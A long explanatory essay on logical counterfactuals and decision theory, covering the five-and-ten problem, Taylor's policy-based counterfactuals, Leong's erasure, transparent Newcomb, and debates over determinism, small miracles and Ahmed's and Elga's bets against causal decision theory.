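The repaired conjecture needed somebody to decide that PA's consistency should stay fixed. Assigning probabilities doesn't settle what should stay fixed either. Suppose an agent guesses whether a distant digit of pi is even or odd, and wins $10 if it is right. It works out that it will guess "even" and that the digit is odd. Somebody still has to decide what stays fixed in order to say what would have happened if it had guessed "odd".

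- If the digit stays the same, the agent would have won.
- If the fact that the guess and the digit *don't match* stays the same, the digit would have been even, and the agent would have lost.

The second answer is silly, but suppose the agent initially gave a probability of 25% to each combination of guess and digit. Whatever the agent guessed, the digit was then equally likely to be even or odd, and the guess was equally likely to be right or wrong. The joint distribution is symmetric between "the digit is odd" and "the guess is wrong", so it gives no reason to hold one fixed rather than the other.

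If the guess were about a coin flip instead of a digit, we would know from physics that the guess doesn't affect how the coin lands. Logical induction provides only a joint distribution over mathematical statements, without this kind of causal knowledge. We also can't decide which fact to hold fixed by preferring the simpler one, because simplicity depends on the vocabulary. If we describe the situation in terms of the guess and whether it is right, the digit becomes the more complicated fact.

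### Exploring a world until it contradicts itself

Taylor argues in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that, in a sense, no account of logical counterfactuals could succeed, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction.

For the agent that returns 10 if 10 > 5, reasoning about the impossible choice quickly leads to a contradiction. If we suppose that the agent returns 5, one step gives its payoff of $5, and another gives the conclusion that 10 is not greater than 5. A reasoner would have to take the first step and stop before the second. A million-line agent allows many more steps before a contradiction, even if its bills pay the same amounts. How far we can safely reason about the five-dollar bill thus depends on how complicated the agent is, which seems irrelevant to what the bill would have paid.

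A paraconsistent logic would let the reasoning continue, because a contradiction in it doesn't imply every statement. *Who's Afraid of Impossible Worlds?* (Mares, 1997) uses one such logic, LP, to extend Lewis's semantics for counterfactuals. In LP, a statement can be true, false, or both. If "agent() = 5" is both true and false, it no longer follows that the agent wins a million dollars.

However, it may no longer follow that the agent wins five. Suppose we write the payout rule as a material conditional, "either agent() is not 5, or world() = 5". Because "agent() = 5" is false as well as true, the first half of the rule is true, so the rule holds even if "world() = 5" is simply false. LP blocks explosion by rejecting the step from "A or B" and "not A" to B, which is the step we need to work out the payoff. We could use a stronger kind of "if" for the payout rule, but then we would have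 to say which rules should use it.

Algebra can also spread a contradiction without using the principle of explosion. If agent() equals both 5 and 10, then 5 = 10. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 0 = 5, and multiplying by 200,000 gives 0 = 1,000,000, so a payoff of $5 equals a payoff of $1,000,000. A useful logic for impossible choices would therefore have to restrict the rules for equations too.

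In *On Counterpossibles*, Bjerring suggests a more flexible approach in which each impossible world obeys some non-classical logic, but different worlds can obey different ones. This works well for statements such as "if intuitionistic logic were correct, the law of excluded middle would fail", where the supposition specifies which logic to use. The supposition "if this program returned 5" doesn't specify one. We could pick whichever logic gives the answers we find intuitive, but the ranking of the bills would then come from our intuitions rather than from the logic.

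A comment under Taylor's post contrasts this approach with a more ordinary way of handling counterfactuals. Suppose we want to know whether the floor would be wet if a vase had not broken. We could add "the vase is not broken" to everything we know and look for a logic that tolerates the contradiction. Or we could first delete "the vase is broken", along with anything that implies it, and then reason as usual. The commenter prefers deletion, which avoids the contradiction but requires choosing what to delete. If an agent's code implies its action, we have to delete either the code or some of the reasoning that leads from it to the action.

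## Replacing the impossible choice with a different program

If an agent's code implies its action, we can avoid the contradiction by changing the code. In each world we compare, the agent runs a program that takes the action in question. Every world is then consistent, but the worlds must differ in something before the action, because somebody must have given the agent a different program.

### The robot that read its own code

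Suppose Taylor's robot reads its own code, A, before it acts. As before, it takes action X, later finds that A could only return X, and wonders what would have happened if it had taken action Y.

If the robot holds fixed everything it saw before choosing, including that its code is A, it has to imagine A returning Y. Taylor answers that this holds too much fixed. A robot that took Y would have had different code, say B, and would have seen B when it looked. The world where the robot takes Y is therefore coherent, but the robot's earlier observations are different in it.

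Taylor distinguishes a robot's code from its *policy*, which is the rule that assigns an action to every possible history of observations. Two programs can have the same policy, but one program cannot have two policies. Any change to the policy therefore requires different code. Here are three robots that each read their own code correctly before acting:

| Policy | Code | What the robot reads | What it does |
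|---|---|---|---|
| Take X whatever it reads | A | "A" | X |
| Take Y whatever it reads | B | "B" | Y |
| Take Y after reading "A", otherwise take X | C | "C" | X |

No robot in the table reads "A" and takes Y. The robot with code C would take Y if somebody showed it "A", but it reads "C" and takes X. Changing what a robot would do after one observation can change which observation it gets, so Taylor compares whole policies instead of single actions.

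This conflicts with a standard assumption that what an agent observes depends only on what it has already done. The same program determines both what the robot reads and what it does, so changing the program changes both, without the robot's action having to change the code retroactively. Taylor accepts the assumption as a simplification in other problems, but warns against using it when an agent learns its own code.

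Taylor concludes that this approach also makes the chicken rule unnecessary. A proof that A returns X shows only that a robot running A doesn't take Y, and implies nothing about what a robot running B would gain. An engineer who knows both A and its output can still ask whether Y would have been better, which was difficult under counterfactual nonrealism.

### Choosing the other program

Many programs return Y, and Taylor agrees that nothing singles out one of them as the alternative. This often doesn't matter. In the five-or-ten world, for example, every program that returns 5 gets $5.

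One commenter suggested using a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as the version that changes the code least, but notes that a program with a special exception may look "stupid", and that a troll like the one at the bridge could punish it for that.

Demski wondered whether changing the code only moves the contradiction back, because the new code would conflict with the process that led the programmers to write the old code. Taylor replied that if the robot had found code B, it should have expected to learn that its programmers wrote B, for reasons that go back further still. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) gives formal rules for this kind of reasoning, which keeps the causal laws intact and changes earlier conditions.

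### The repeated choice between five and ten

Demski's main objection is that a world where the agent has other code may also differ in ways that are irrelevant to the choice. Suppose an agent has faced the two bills many times, with the $10 bill always on the left and the $5 bill on the right, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to consider worlds where its program goes right despite that experience. Such a program is strange, and the worlds that produce it may be strange too. Perhaps the bill on the right is usually worth $100 in those worlds.

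Suppose that in the worlds where it goes right, the agent gives probability *q* to a payoff of $100 and otherwise expects $5. Going right is then worth 100*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 95*q*. If *q* is above 1/19, or about 5%, this is more than $10, so the agent goes right and gets $5.

Demski also sketched how the agent might keep making this mistake, using a series of programs with built-in exceptions. Program N goes right if there have been at least N rounds and it has gone right in at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of these programs are in worlds much richer than the real one, the agent can expect to find one of these lucky programs by about N = 10. Whenever the agent's own share of right turns falls to 10%, that program would go right, so going right looks attractive.

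An agent like this would never learn to go left more than 90% of the time. On average it would win at most 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $5 = $9.50 a round, when it could easily get $10. Demski admits that the argument is loose. It needs lucky worlds that match everything the agent has seen, including the $5 it got on earlier right turns.

Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed is stranger still. Suppose the agent's code maximizes its winnings, and going left is obviously best. There are three ways to make sense of its going right:

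- Going right does maximize its winnings.
- The agent is maximizing something else.
- The agent isn't maximizing anything.

Someone who holds the maximizing code fixed has to accept the first explanation, which Taylor considers the hardest to imagine. An agent that plans to go right on round 100 should instead expect to find that its code is not a pure maximizer's.

This is a good argument that different code is the more natural supposition, but it doesn't fully answer Demski's worry about the payoffs. An agent that considers the most natural world in which it goes right may still misjudge what the bill on the right is worth. After hearing the reply, Demski found Taylor's approach more plausible but still expected it to run into this problem.

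Taylor compared the problem to the earlier case of the smoking lesion. Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. With the earlier numbers, the worlds where the agent smokes are worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 on average, and the worlds where it refrains are worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. An agent that compares whole worlds therefore refrains from smoking, as it would under standard evidential decision theory.

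The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reason in a similar way. An agent that considers an action its policy never takes can infer that it lives in a different universe. Take two copies of an agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. To evaluate defecting, one copy can suppose that both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. Given that it defects, the other copy defects with probability ε/ε = 1, however small ε is. Defecting is therefore worth 1 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it gets from cooperating.

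But experience doesn't test beliefs about actions the agent never takes. The paper proves that, for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs for each agent that make its policy look best and that its observations never contradict. For example, an agent might be convinced that any change in its behavior would be catastrophic, and so never find out that it is wrong.

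Taylor later moved back towards counterfactual nonrealism, partly because letting the code vary requires a collection of deterministic universes instead of just one.

### Raw counterfactuals and erasure

Leong also wants to compare only consistent worlds. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* calls these *raw counterfactuals*. We build them by altering parts of a causal model of the actual world so that the whole remains consistent.

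Intervening on an action at the last moment doesn't meet this standard. It describes a person who has been disposed to defect all along and then suddenly cooperates. Leong considers this a useful shortcut, because we could usually adjust the person's past to fit without affecting the payoffs. The shortcut fails in Newcomb's problem, where adjusting the past also changes the prediction.

How many consistent worlds there are depends on what we take as known. In *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, two players each choose A or B, and each gets 10 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Player 1 is going to choose A. If player 2 knows only that both will choose the same letter, there are two consistent worlds, one where both choose A and one where both choose B. If player 2 knows only that player 1 will choose A, there are again two, and player 1 chooses A in both. If player 2 knows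 both facts, the only consistent world is the one where both choose A. The three cases differ physically only in what player 2 has been told.

When only one world is left, Leong erases some knowledge about the agent until there are several. In the five-or-ten world, Leong erases the fact that the agent maximizes its winnings, along with everything else about the agent except that it takes the five with some probability *p* and the ten with probability 1 − *p*. Each value of *p* describes a possible agent, whose average payoff is:

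5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*

This is highest when *p* is 0, so the best agent always takes the ten. The comparison is between different agents, so it involves no contradiction and no random exploration. Leong thinks an agent loses nothing here by forgetting that it is a maximizer, and describes the chicken rule as a trick for acting as though it had forgotten.

### Transparent Newcomb

The main example of erasure is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The agent sees the million in the box, which the predictor fills only for agents that would take that box alone after seeing it full.

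No consistent world contains the $1,001,000 that taking both boxes would pay if the million were already there, because an agent that would take both boxes never sees the million. Leong erases the fact that the box is full. Agents that would take one box then see a full box and get $1,000,000, while agents that would take both see an empty box and get $1,000, so taking one box is better.

This leaves a puzzle about the predictor, which has to work out what an agent would do in a situation that the agent may be unable to get into. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, also by Leong, solves this by giving the agent an *input* that represents the situation. A program can respond to the input "full" even if there is no full box. We can write the whole problem as a program in which 1 again means taking one box:

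```
def world(agent):
    box  = 1000000 if agent("full") == 1 else 0
    seen = "full" if box > 0 else "empty"
    if agent(seen) == 1: return box
    return box + 1000
```

There are four deterministic policies:

| After "full" | After "empty" | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Full box | 1,000,000 |
| One box | Both | Full box | 1,000,000 |
| Both | One box | Empty box | 0 |
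| Both | Both | Empty box | 1,000 |

Every row is a consistent run of the program. The same technique works for Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver rescues a stranded traveler only if the traveler will pay 50 once they reach town. Being left in the desert counts as a loss of 1,000,000. A traveler who would never pay is never driven to town, but the driver can still work out how the traveler would respond to the input "you are in town".

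Erasing too much can leave an action without a definite payoff. Leong adds another choice to the transparent version. After taking one box, the agent picks either $1,000 or $2,000 more. After taking both, it picks either nothing or $10 million more. If we erase everything about how the agent chooses, "take one box" could lead to two different totals. Leong's solution is to compare plans that cover every choice:

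| Plan | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Take one box, then $1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Take one box, then $2,000 | 1,002,000 |
| Take both boxes, then nothing | 1,000 |
| Take both boxes, then $10 million | 10,001,000 |

The best plan now begins with taking both boxes.

### What to erase

In the discussion under Leong's post, Demski objected that erasure doesn't simplify the problem much because it leaves too many choices open. A decision theorist can look at a problem from outside and judge what to forget, but the agent can't. Leong replied that the proposal was at an early stage. Even if someone had to decide by hand what to erase in each problem, the results could reveal the assumptions behind our intuitions about counterfactuals.

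Leong soon found erasure awkward even in transparent Newcomb, because the question is about an agent that sees a full box, and erasure deletes the fact that the agent sees one. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* (2019) instead weakens this fact, so that the agent either sees a full box or is only simulated by the predictor as seeing one.

A commenter wrote a short program to show that taking both boxes is consistent. Leong did not dispute the program but replied that someone still has to justify it as a formalization of the problem, which normally specifies that *you* see a full box, not that either you or a simulation of you does.

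Two days later, Leong suggested in *Counterfactuals as a Matter of Social Convention* (2019) that the wording of a problem may already indicate which facts hold in every world. "The box contains $1 million" is ambiguous. "The box contains either nothing or $1 million, and in this case it contains $1 million" makes clear that the amount can vary. Readers also usually assume that the rules of a game stay the same whatever the player does. If the wording establishes what can vary, there may be nothing to erase. This helps people interpret puzzles, but a robot that comes across two bills has no problem statement to interpret.

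### Which worlds are fair to compare

Leong's *What makes counterfactuals comparable?* draws an analogy with a medical trial. If the people who took aspirin were healthy and most of the others had cancer, the difference in their pain would be poor evidence of aspirin's effect. A causal decision theorist can make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem. The opaque box is full for the agent that takes one box and empty for the agent that takes both, so comparing their payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000 seems unfair.

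Most people accept this kind of complaint in the smoking case, where they think it is wrong to compare smokers who have the lesion with nonsmokers who don't. Leong asks why the complaint should succeed there but fail in Newcomb's problem, and leaves the question open. According to functional decision theory, the difference is that a prediction, unlike a lesion, depends on the agent's decision function. But Leong hoped to use consistent worlds to work out what depends on the agent's decision, so relying on this distinction would be circular.

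In the comments, Leong reported having moved away from erasure, because people also construct counterfactuals in other ways.

### A chooser outside the worlds

In *Decisions*, Leong argues for letting all the consequences of a choice run backwards as well as forwards in time. Newcomb's problem requires at least some earlier facts to vary with the choice, and Leong sees no obvious place to stop. The result is one complete universe for each option. We then imagine an agent outside these universes who picks the one with the highest payoff. In Newcomb's problem, this agent prefers the universe where the person inside takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

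One might object that this only moves the problem, since we now have to explain how the outside agent can choose. Leong replies that Newcomb's problem was difficult because the prediction depended on the chooser's decision. The outside agent doesn't belong to any of the universes, so we can ignore its past, which has no effect on the payoffs. We can therefore treat all its options as open without creating a contradiction.

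Leong concedes that this brings back the ordinary idea of choice, in which several options are really available, but argues that the idea may be too basic to do without, so we can only start from it and refine it. This makes the comparison coherent, but it doesn't explain how an agent inside one of the universes selects an action.

### From "what if it did otherwise?" to "which program does best?"

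The outside chooser is easier to understand as a programmer deciding what to install in a robot. The programmer asks which program does best, whereas the original question was what would happen if *this* program did otherwise. In code, the constant program world() becomes world(agent), a function that takes a program as its input. We can evaluate it for "return 5" and for "return 10", just as a chess program can evaluate result() for any legal move. Demski describes such a problem as a world with a hole in it, into which an agent can be placed.

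Demski's essay *Coherent Care* uses this idea to define a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a payoff and a record of what happened. The function can run the procedure several times on different inputs, but it cannot read the procedure's code. Under this definition, taking one box in transparent Newcomb is better because procedures that do so get more money.

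One way to reconcile the two sides is to say that they are answering different questions. Causal decision theorists advise someone who is already looking at the boxes, while their opponents choose a procedure to install.

Demski resists this, because advice can assume a situation that nobody who follows it could be in. In the smoking case, everyone who follows causal decision theory smokes. An agent that knows it follows the theory therefore can't believe both that smoking is linked to the lesion and that the link applies to people like itself. We can check whether an agent's beliefs match what happens by running its decision procedure inside the problem.

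We can learn about actions by comparing programs only if the world is barred from reading their code. Suppose a world pays each program the value of the bill it takes, plus a $10 bonus if the program has eight characters or fewer. "return 5" has eight characters and gets $15, while "return 10" has nine and gets $10. The program that takes the $5 bill does better, even though the $10 bill is worth more.

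In the ordinary five-or-ten world, the program "return 5" got $5, and "return 10" would have gotten $10 in its place. This gives an engineer a good reason to replace the program, but it doesn't show that "return 5" could itself have gotten $10.

A deliberating agent can make the same comparison and then do what the best policy prescribes. It never has to suppose that its own code returns something other than what it does, because the policies it rejects belong to other programs. But it does have to know every place where the world runs its program, so it can still go wrong if it misses a disguised copy such as agent2().

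## Options under deterministic laws of physics

The code of a program without input is enough to refute every action but one. The laws of physics are usually not enough to do this. Newton's laws are compatible with a world where you raise your hand at noon and with a world where you keep it down. To work out which of these happens, we also need the state of the world at some earlier time. For an agent that takes the ten-dollar bill, the physical version of the argument is:

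1. At some time in the distant past, the state of the world was H.
2. The laws of nature, L, are deterministic.
3. H and L together entail that the agent takes the ten.
4. So in every possible world where the agent takes the five, H or L is false.

Taking the five is consistent with L alone and with H alone, and conflicts only with the two together. Deterministic laws are like a program that takes an initial state as input and returns a whole history. Some initial states give consistent histories that obey the laws and in which the agent takes the five. By contrast, the program "return 10" does not return 5 in any possible world.

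A robot that runs "return 10" could still pick up the five without breaking any law of physics, for example if a stray particle disturbed its circuits. This scenario involves no mathematical falsehood, but the robot would be malfunctioning rather than choosing differently.

### Laws that allow only one history

Some laws would allow only one initial state. Chen (2024), in *Strong Determinism*, calls a theory *strongly* deterministic if exactly one possible world obeys its laws. Such a universe resembles a constant program, because it has no input to vary.

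Any deterministic theory becomes strongly deterministic if we add the exact initial state as another law. In Newtonian physics, specifying the state of N particles takes 6N numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum. Chen doesn't count such a list as a law, because we expect fundamental laws to be simple.

A simpler example comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches. Chen's version combines a deterministic law of change with a simple law that specifies a single initial quantum state. These laws entail the state of all the branches together, but not which branch you are in. So you could know the laws and still be unsure who will win the next election in your branch.

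If we evaluate counterfactuals using only worlds that obey the laws of physics, strong determinism makes every counterfactual about a different state of the universe vacuously true. Chen suggests that we could instead compare similar systems within the one universe, or allow suppositions that break the laws.

### The consequence argument

Incompatibilists hold that nobody has free will if determinism is true, and compatibilists disagree. Peter van Inwagen's 1975 consequence argument is a leading argument for incompatibilism. In philosopher Ted Sider's version, from a teaching handout, a man called J did not raise his hand at time T. P0 is the state of the world at some time before J's birth, P is its state at T, and L is the laws of nature.

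1. If determinism is true, P0 and L together entail P.
2. P entails that J did not raise his hand.
3. So if J could have raised his hand, he could have rendered P false.
4. In that case, he could have rendered "P0 and L" false. (As a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains, P0 and L can't both be true if P is false.)
5. In that case, he could have rendered L false. (He could not have changed anything that happened before he was born.)
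6. But it was not in J's power to render L false.
7. So under determinism, he was unable to raise his hand.

David Lewis answered in 1981 that "could have rendered false" has two meanings, which Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, discusses:

- In the weak sense, J could have done something such that, if he had done it, the statement would have been false.
- In the strong sense, J could have done something that would itself have falsified the statement, or would have caused an event that did.

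Lewis accepts that J could have rendered L false in the weak sense, so step 6 fails on that reading. J was able to raise his hand, and if he had, some law would have been broken. But the violation would have been a tiny event shortly before he raised it, probably in J's brain. Raising his hand would neither have been that event nor have caused it, so J was not able to break a law.

Step 5 fails on the strong reading because an act can conflict with two statements together without conflicting with either one. For example, the statements might be that Quentin is asleep and that Polly raises her arm if and only if Quentin is awake. If Polly raises her arm, the statements can't both be true, but either one could be.

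In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, Uzquiano quotes Lewis's imagined opponent, who asks whether Lewis can also bend spoons. Lewis can answer that he claims only the weak ability. According to Pruss, this requires Lewis to reject the principle that if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. The principle is doubtful anyway, since I can go outside, and the sun would be shining if I did, but I can't make the sun shine.

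An incompatibilist may still think that Lewis has avoided the problem instead of solving it, because for J to raise his hand, a small miracle would have to happen first, and J has no way to bring one about.

### Changing the laws or changing the past

Lewis's reply relies on a claim about what would have been different if J had raised his hand. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, points out that we need some such claim whatever we think about free will. Suppose that determinism is true and that you did not blink just now. Three plausible statements then lead to an absurd result:

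- If you had blinked, the distant past would have been the same.
- If you had blinked, the actual laws would still have been true.
- If two things would both have been true, anything that follows from them would have been true as well.

The actual past and laws entail that you did not blink. So if you had blinked, you would not have blinked.

Lewis gives up the second statement. In the closest worlds where you blink, everything matches the actual world until shortly before the blink. Then a "small miracle" occurs, such as the firing of a neuron that did not fire in the actual world, and afterwards events follow the actual laws again.

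Dorr objects that Lewis's view has bizarre consequences for everyday statements. In his example, Frank is a philosopher who has spent his career defending a true deterministic theory. On Lewis's view, if somebody had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have occurred and the theory would have been false, so Frank would have spent his career defending a mistake. Frank could also avoid regretting any foolish act by telling himself that his life's work would have been wrong if he hadn't done it.

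Dorr gives up the first statement instead. If you had blinked, the past would have been different all the way back, but only in microscopic ways. Lewis had doubted that this was possible, because small differences tend to grow quickly into big ones. Dorr gives two reasons for thinking that it is:

- In our best deterministic theories, nearby starting states lead to nearby later states. We can therefore keep a world as close to the actual one as we like, for any finite time, by starting it close enough.
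- Because small differences grow quickly, worlds that have been almost identical until now can soon diverge. Among the law-abiding worlds that closely match ours until a roulette wheel spins, there are some where the ball lands on each number.

Some suppositions need larger changes. If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday, its path would have had to be different for weeks or even years beforehand. Dorr suggests that we could still hold the Earth's approximate history fixed.

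Another objection is that Dorr's account seems to involve backward causation, because it makes the distant past depend on what you do now. Dorr replies that Lewis's account also makes part of the past, the moments just before an act, depend on the act. Both accounts therefore have to deny that this kind of dependence is always causation.

Dorr also applies the blinking puzzle to the consequence argument. One version of that argument rests on the premises that the past and the laws would have been the same if J had done any of the things he could do. These premises are plausible for the same reasons as the first two statements about blinking, one of which must be false if we accept the third. Incompatibilists therefore need a special reason to trust the matching premises about ability. But a different past is possible only if it is consistent with the laws. Chen notes that a similar defense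 of free will by the philosopher Barry Loewer fails under strong determinism, because a different past would then require different laws.

### An attempt to keep both

Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, keeps the first two statements and gives up the third. On this account, a counterfactual is true if it holds in some correct causal model when we set its "if" part by intervention. One correct model contains your choice and whether a miracle occurs. Neither influences the other, so changing the choice produces no miracle. Another contains your choice and the initial state of the universe, and changing the choice does not change that state.

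Under deterministic laws, you cannot choose differently if the initial state is the same and no miracle occurs. The variables in a correct model must be able to take any combination of values, so no such model can include your choice, the initial state, and whether a miracle occurs. We can therefore conclude that if you had chosen differently, the laws would have held, and separately that the initial state would have been the same, but we cannot conclude that both would have been true together.

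Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, raises eleven objections to Gallow's account. One concerns two deals. With the first, you win $1 if there is no miracle and lose $1 if there is. With the second, you win $1 if the initial state is what you think it is and lose $1 otherwise. On Gallow's account, you should accept both. But the account doesn't determine whether you should accept a single deal that combines them, because no model contains everything the combined deal depends on.

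A more damaging example shows that the account may not keep the past fixed. Suppose the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. Given the actual initial state and this value, a certain event happened last century and you now decline a bet that it didn't. If the number were 0 and the initial state were the same, the event would never have happened and you would accept the bet.

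A model could contain your bet, the initial state, and whether the laws have this general form. These three can take any combination of values, because the general form doesn't specify the number. If we hold the form and the initial state fixed and you accept the bet, the number has to be 0. So if you had bet that the event never happened, it would never have happened.

Schwarz also points out that the account needs more than one "closest" world in which you do what you actually do, including some where a miracle occurs, because otherwise the choice and the miracle would count as linked. Gallow replied in the comments that you can make the same choice in slightly different ways. This reply is reasonable for ordinary choices, but it makes closeness a more technical notion than similarity to the actual world.

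### A bet on the past

These accounts can disagree about what an agent should do. Arif Ahmed's manuscript *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes an offer that Billy makes to Suzie. Billy has a slip of paper that says: "The state of the world long ago, together with the actual laws, determines that Suzie now takes Bet 2." Suzie believes in determinism and has to choose one of two bets:

| | The slip is true | The slip is false |
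|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Causal decision theory, as usually understood, holds the distant past fixed. If Suzie gives the slip a probability of *p*, the expected payoffs are:

- Bet 1: 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1
- Bet 2: *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead of Bet 2, whatever *p* is. But the slip is true if Suzie takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1, so taking Bet 2 always wins $1 and taking Bet 1 always loses $1. As in the prisoner's dilemma with a copy, the recommendation to take Bet 1 relies on outcomes that cannot occur, in this case winning $10 and losing $10.

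Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. This included causal decision theorists, who denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. Many of them defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the bet is harder for them to dismiss than that problem is. The bet also requires only a belief in determinism, not a superhuman predictor.

Nor does it help to say that the laws involve chance. Suppose that whichever bet Suzie takes, there is an 80% chance that some fact about the distant past matches it. Billy changes the payoffs to:

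| | The fact matches Bet 2 | The fact matches Bet 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $3 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $3 |

Bet 1 still pays $2 more in each column, so causal decision theory recommends it. But people who take Bet 1 lose an average of $0.20 (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3), while people who take Bet 2 win an average of $0.20.

On Dorr's account, Suzie's choice makes a difference to the microscopic past. If she took Bet 2, the slip would be true, and if she took Bet 1, it would be false. A causal decision theory that uses these counterfactuals recommends Bet 2.

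### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's other case causes trouble for small miracles. Alice is confident that a certain deterministic theory, D, is true. She must either affirm or deny it, and all she wants is to speak the truth. She gets 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If she holds the past fixed, there are three possibilities:

| How D depends on what she says | Affirm | Deny |
|---|---|---|
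| D would be true if she affirmed it and false if she denied it | 1 | 1 |
| D would be false if she affirmed it and true if she denied it | 0 | 0 |
| D would be false either way | 0 | 1 |

Affirming D would be better only if D were true whether Alice affirmed or denied it. But D and the past together settle what she says, so D can't be true in both cases if the past is the same. Denying D is therefore never worse, and it is sometimes better. So under causal decision theory with small miracles, Alice should deny a theory that she is almost sure is true.

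Dorr's account avoids this by holding the laws fixed, but Gallow describes a bet that causes the same trouble for changed pasts. You are certain that the initial state of the universe was *c*, and you choose between:

| | The initial state was *c* | It was something else |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

If you take A, you get $10, but B would have paid $11, because the initial state would have been different if you had taken B. If you take B, you get $1, and A would have paid nothing, for the same reason. B looks $1 better whichever bet you take, but this is a mistake, because people who take A get $10 and people who take B get $1. The same mistake arises if the bets are on "there is no miracle" instead of "the initial state was *c*", and a small miracle would have occurred if you had taken the other bet.

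Dorr can answer that Gallow's bet is far less realistic than Alice's. The laws may be simple enough for someone to believe, but a description of the past detailed enough to settle a human choice would be too complicated for anyone to grasp. This is a reason to trust our judgment about Alice more, but it doesn't make B a good bet.

Gallow's own account holds both the past and the laws fixed, so it recommends A in both versions. But because it holds the past fixed, it presumably still recommends that Suzie take Bet 1.

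### Why no simple repair works

*Decision-making under determinism* (Schwarz 2014) describes the underlying problem. Causal decision theory requires us to hold fixed whatever we can't influence. We can't influence the past or the laws of physics, but together they imply what we will do, which is what we want to vary.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, uses two problems to prove that the difficulty affects every theory that ranks an act by its expected payoff on the supposition that the agent performs it. These theories include evidential decision theory and most versions of causal decision theory.

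In the first, an agent who thinks a deterministic theory D is probably true raises her hand to endorse it or keeps her hand down to deny it. She wants only to be right, so she should raise her hand. The second is a version of Newcomb's problem. Let H be the statement that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She badly wants H to be true, and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. Since she can't influence the past, a causal decision theorist says that she should keep it down. No theory of this kind gives both answers:

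1. In any world where D is true and she raises her hand, H is true. So supposing that she raises it, H is at least as probable as D.
2. In any world where H is true and she keeps her hand down, D is false. So supposing that she keeps it down, H is at most as probable as not-D.
3. To get the first problem right, the theory must make D more probable, supposing that she raises her hand, than not-D is, supposing that she keeps it down.
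4. H is therefore more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she keeps it down.
5. If she wants H badly enough, the theory then tells her to raise her hand in the second problem.

Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds both answers attractive and doesn't say which to give up. We could hold different things fixed in different problems, the laws in the first and the past in the second. But then we would need a rule for problems that combine the two.

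### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson (not the Williamson who defends vacuism) keep the usual counterfactuals but let only some of them influence the choice. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) gives the example of Simone, who can bet on a statement about the past that she considers 99% likely. The bet wins her a $10,000 car if the statement is true and loses her $10 if it is false. But she knows that if the statement is true, it and the laws together determine that she will not bet.

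Calculated the ordinary way, the bet is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But Simone can't win the car unless the laws are broken. "If the statement is true, I would win a car if I bet" may be correct, but it gives her no reason to bet.

Sandgren and Williamson's theory has three steps:

1. For each act, ignore any outcome that the agent is certain would break the laws.
2. Adjust the probabilities of the remaining possibilities so that they add up to 1.
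3. Calculate the expected payoff in the usual causal way.

For Simone, the only remaining outcome of betting is a loss of $10, so she should refuse. For Suzie, the theory excludes the $10 win and the $10 loss, which leaves a loss of $1 from Bet 1 and a win of $1 from Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, the agent doesn't know that any outcome would break the laws, so the theory recommends taking both boxes, as ordinary causal decision theory does.

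James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, responds differently. Joyce thinks that Suzie has no real decision to make, because each possible state of the past leaves only one act open. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case that has three acts and three possible states:

| | State 1 rules out A | State 2 rules out B | State 3 rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
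| C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In each state the agent can perform two of the acts, so it has a real choice. But A yields 100 only in the state where the agent cannot perform it. A sensible agent chooses B or C, and to do so it has to ignore the 100.

The theory's weakness is that it treats certainty as special. If Suzie is only 99% sure that the past determines her choice in the way the slip describes, no outcome is certain to break the laws. On a strict reading, the theory then recommends Bet 1 again, although she can still expect to lose money on it. Sandgren and Williamson also consider ignoring outcomes that are merely very likely to break the laws, but any threshold looks arbitrary. They don't choose between these versions.

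Boris Kment's proposal, which Elga also discusses, handles uncertainty more smoothly. To evaluate an act, the agent assumes that the act is compatible with every fact beyond the agent's influence. Suzie therefore assumes that the slip is false when she evaluates Bet 1 and that it is true when she evaluates Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. If an agent isn't sure whether such facts determine its choice, Kment averages the evidential and causal evaluations, with weights that depend on how likely the agent thinks it is that they do. A belief about determinism can then change what someone should do in Newcomb's problem.

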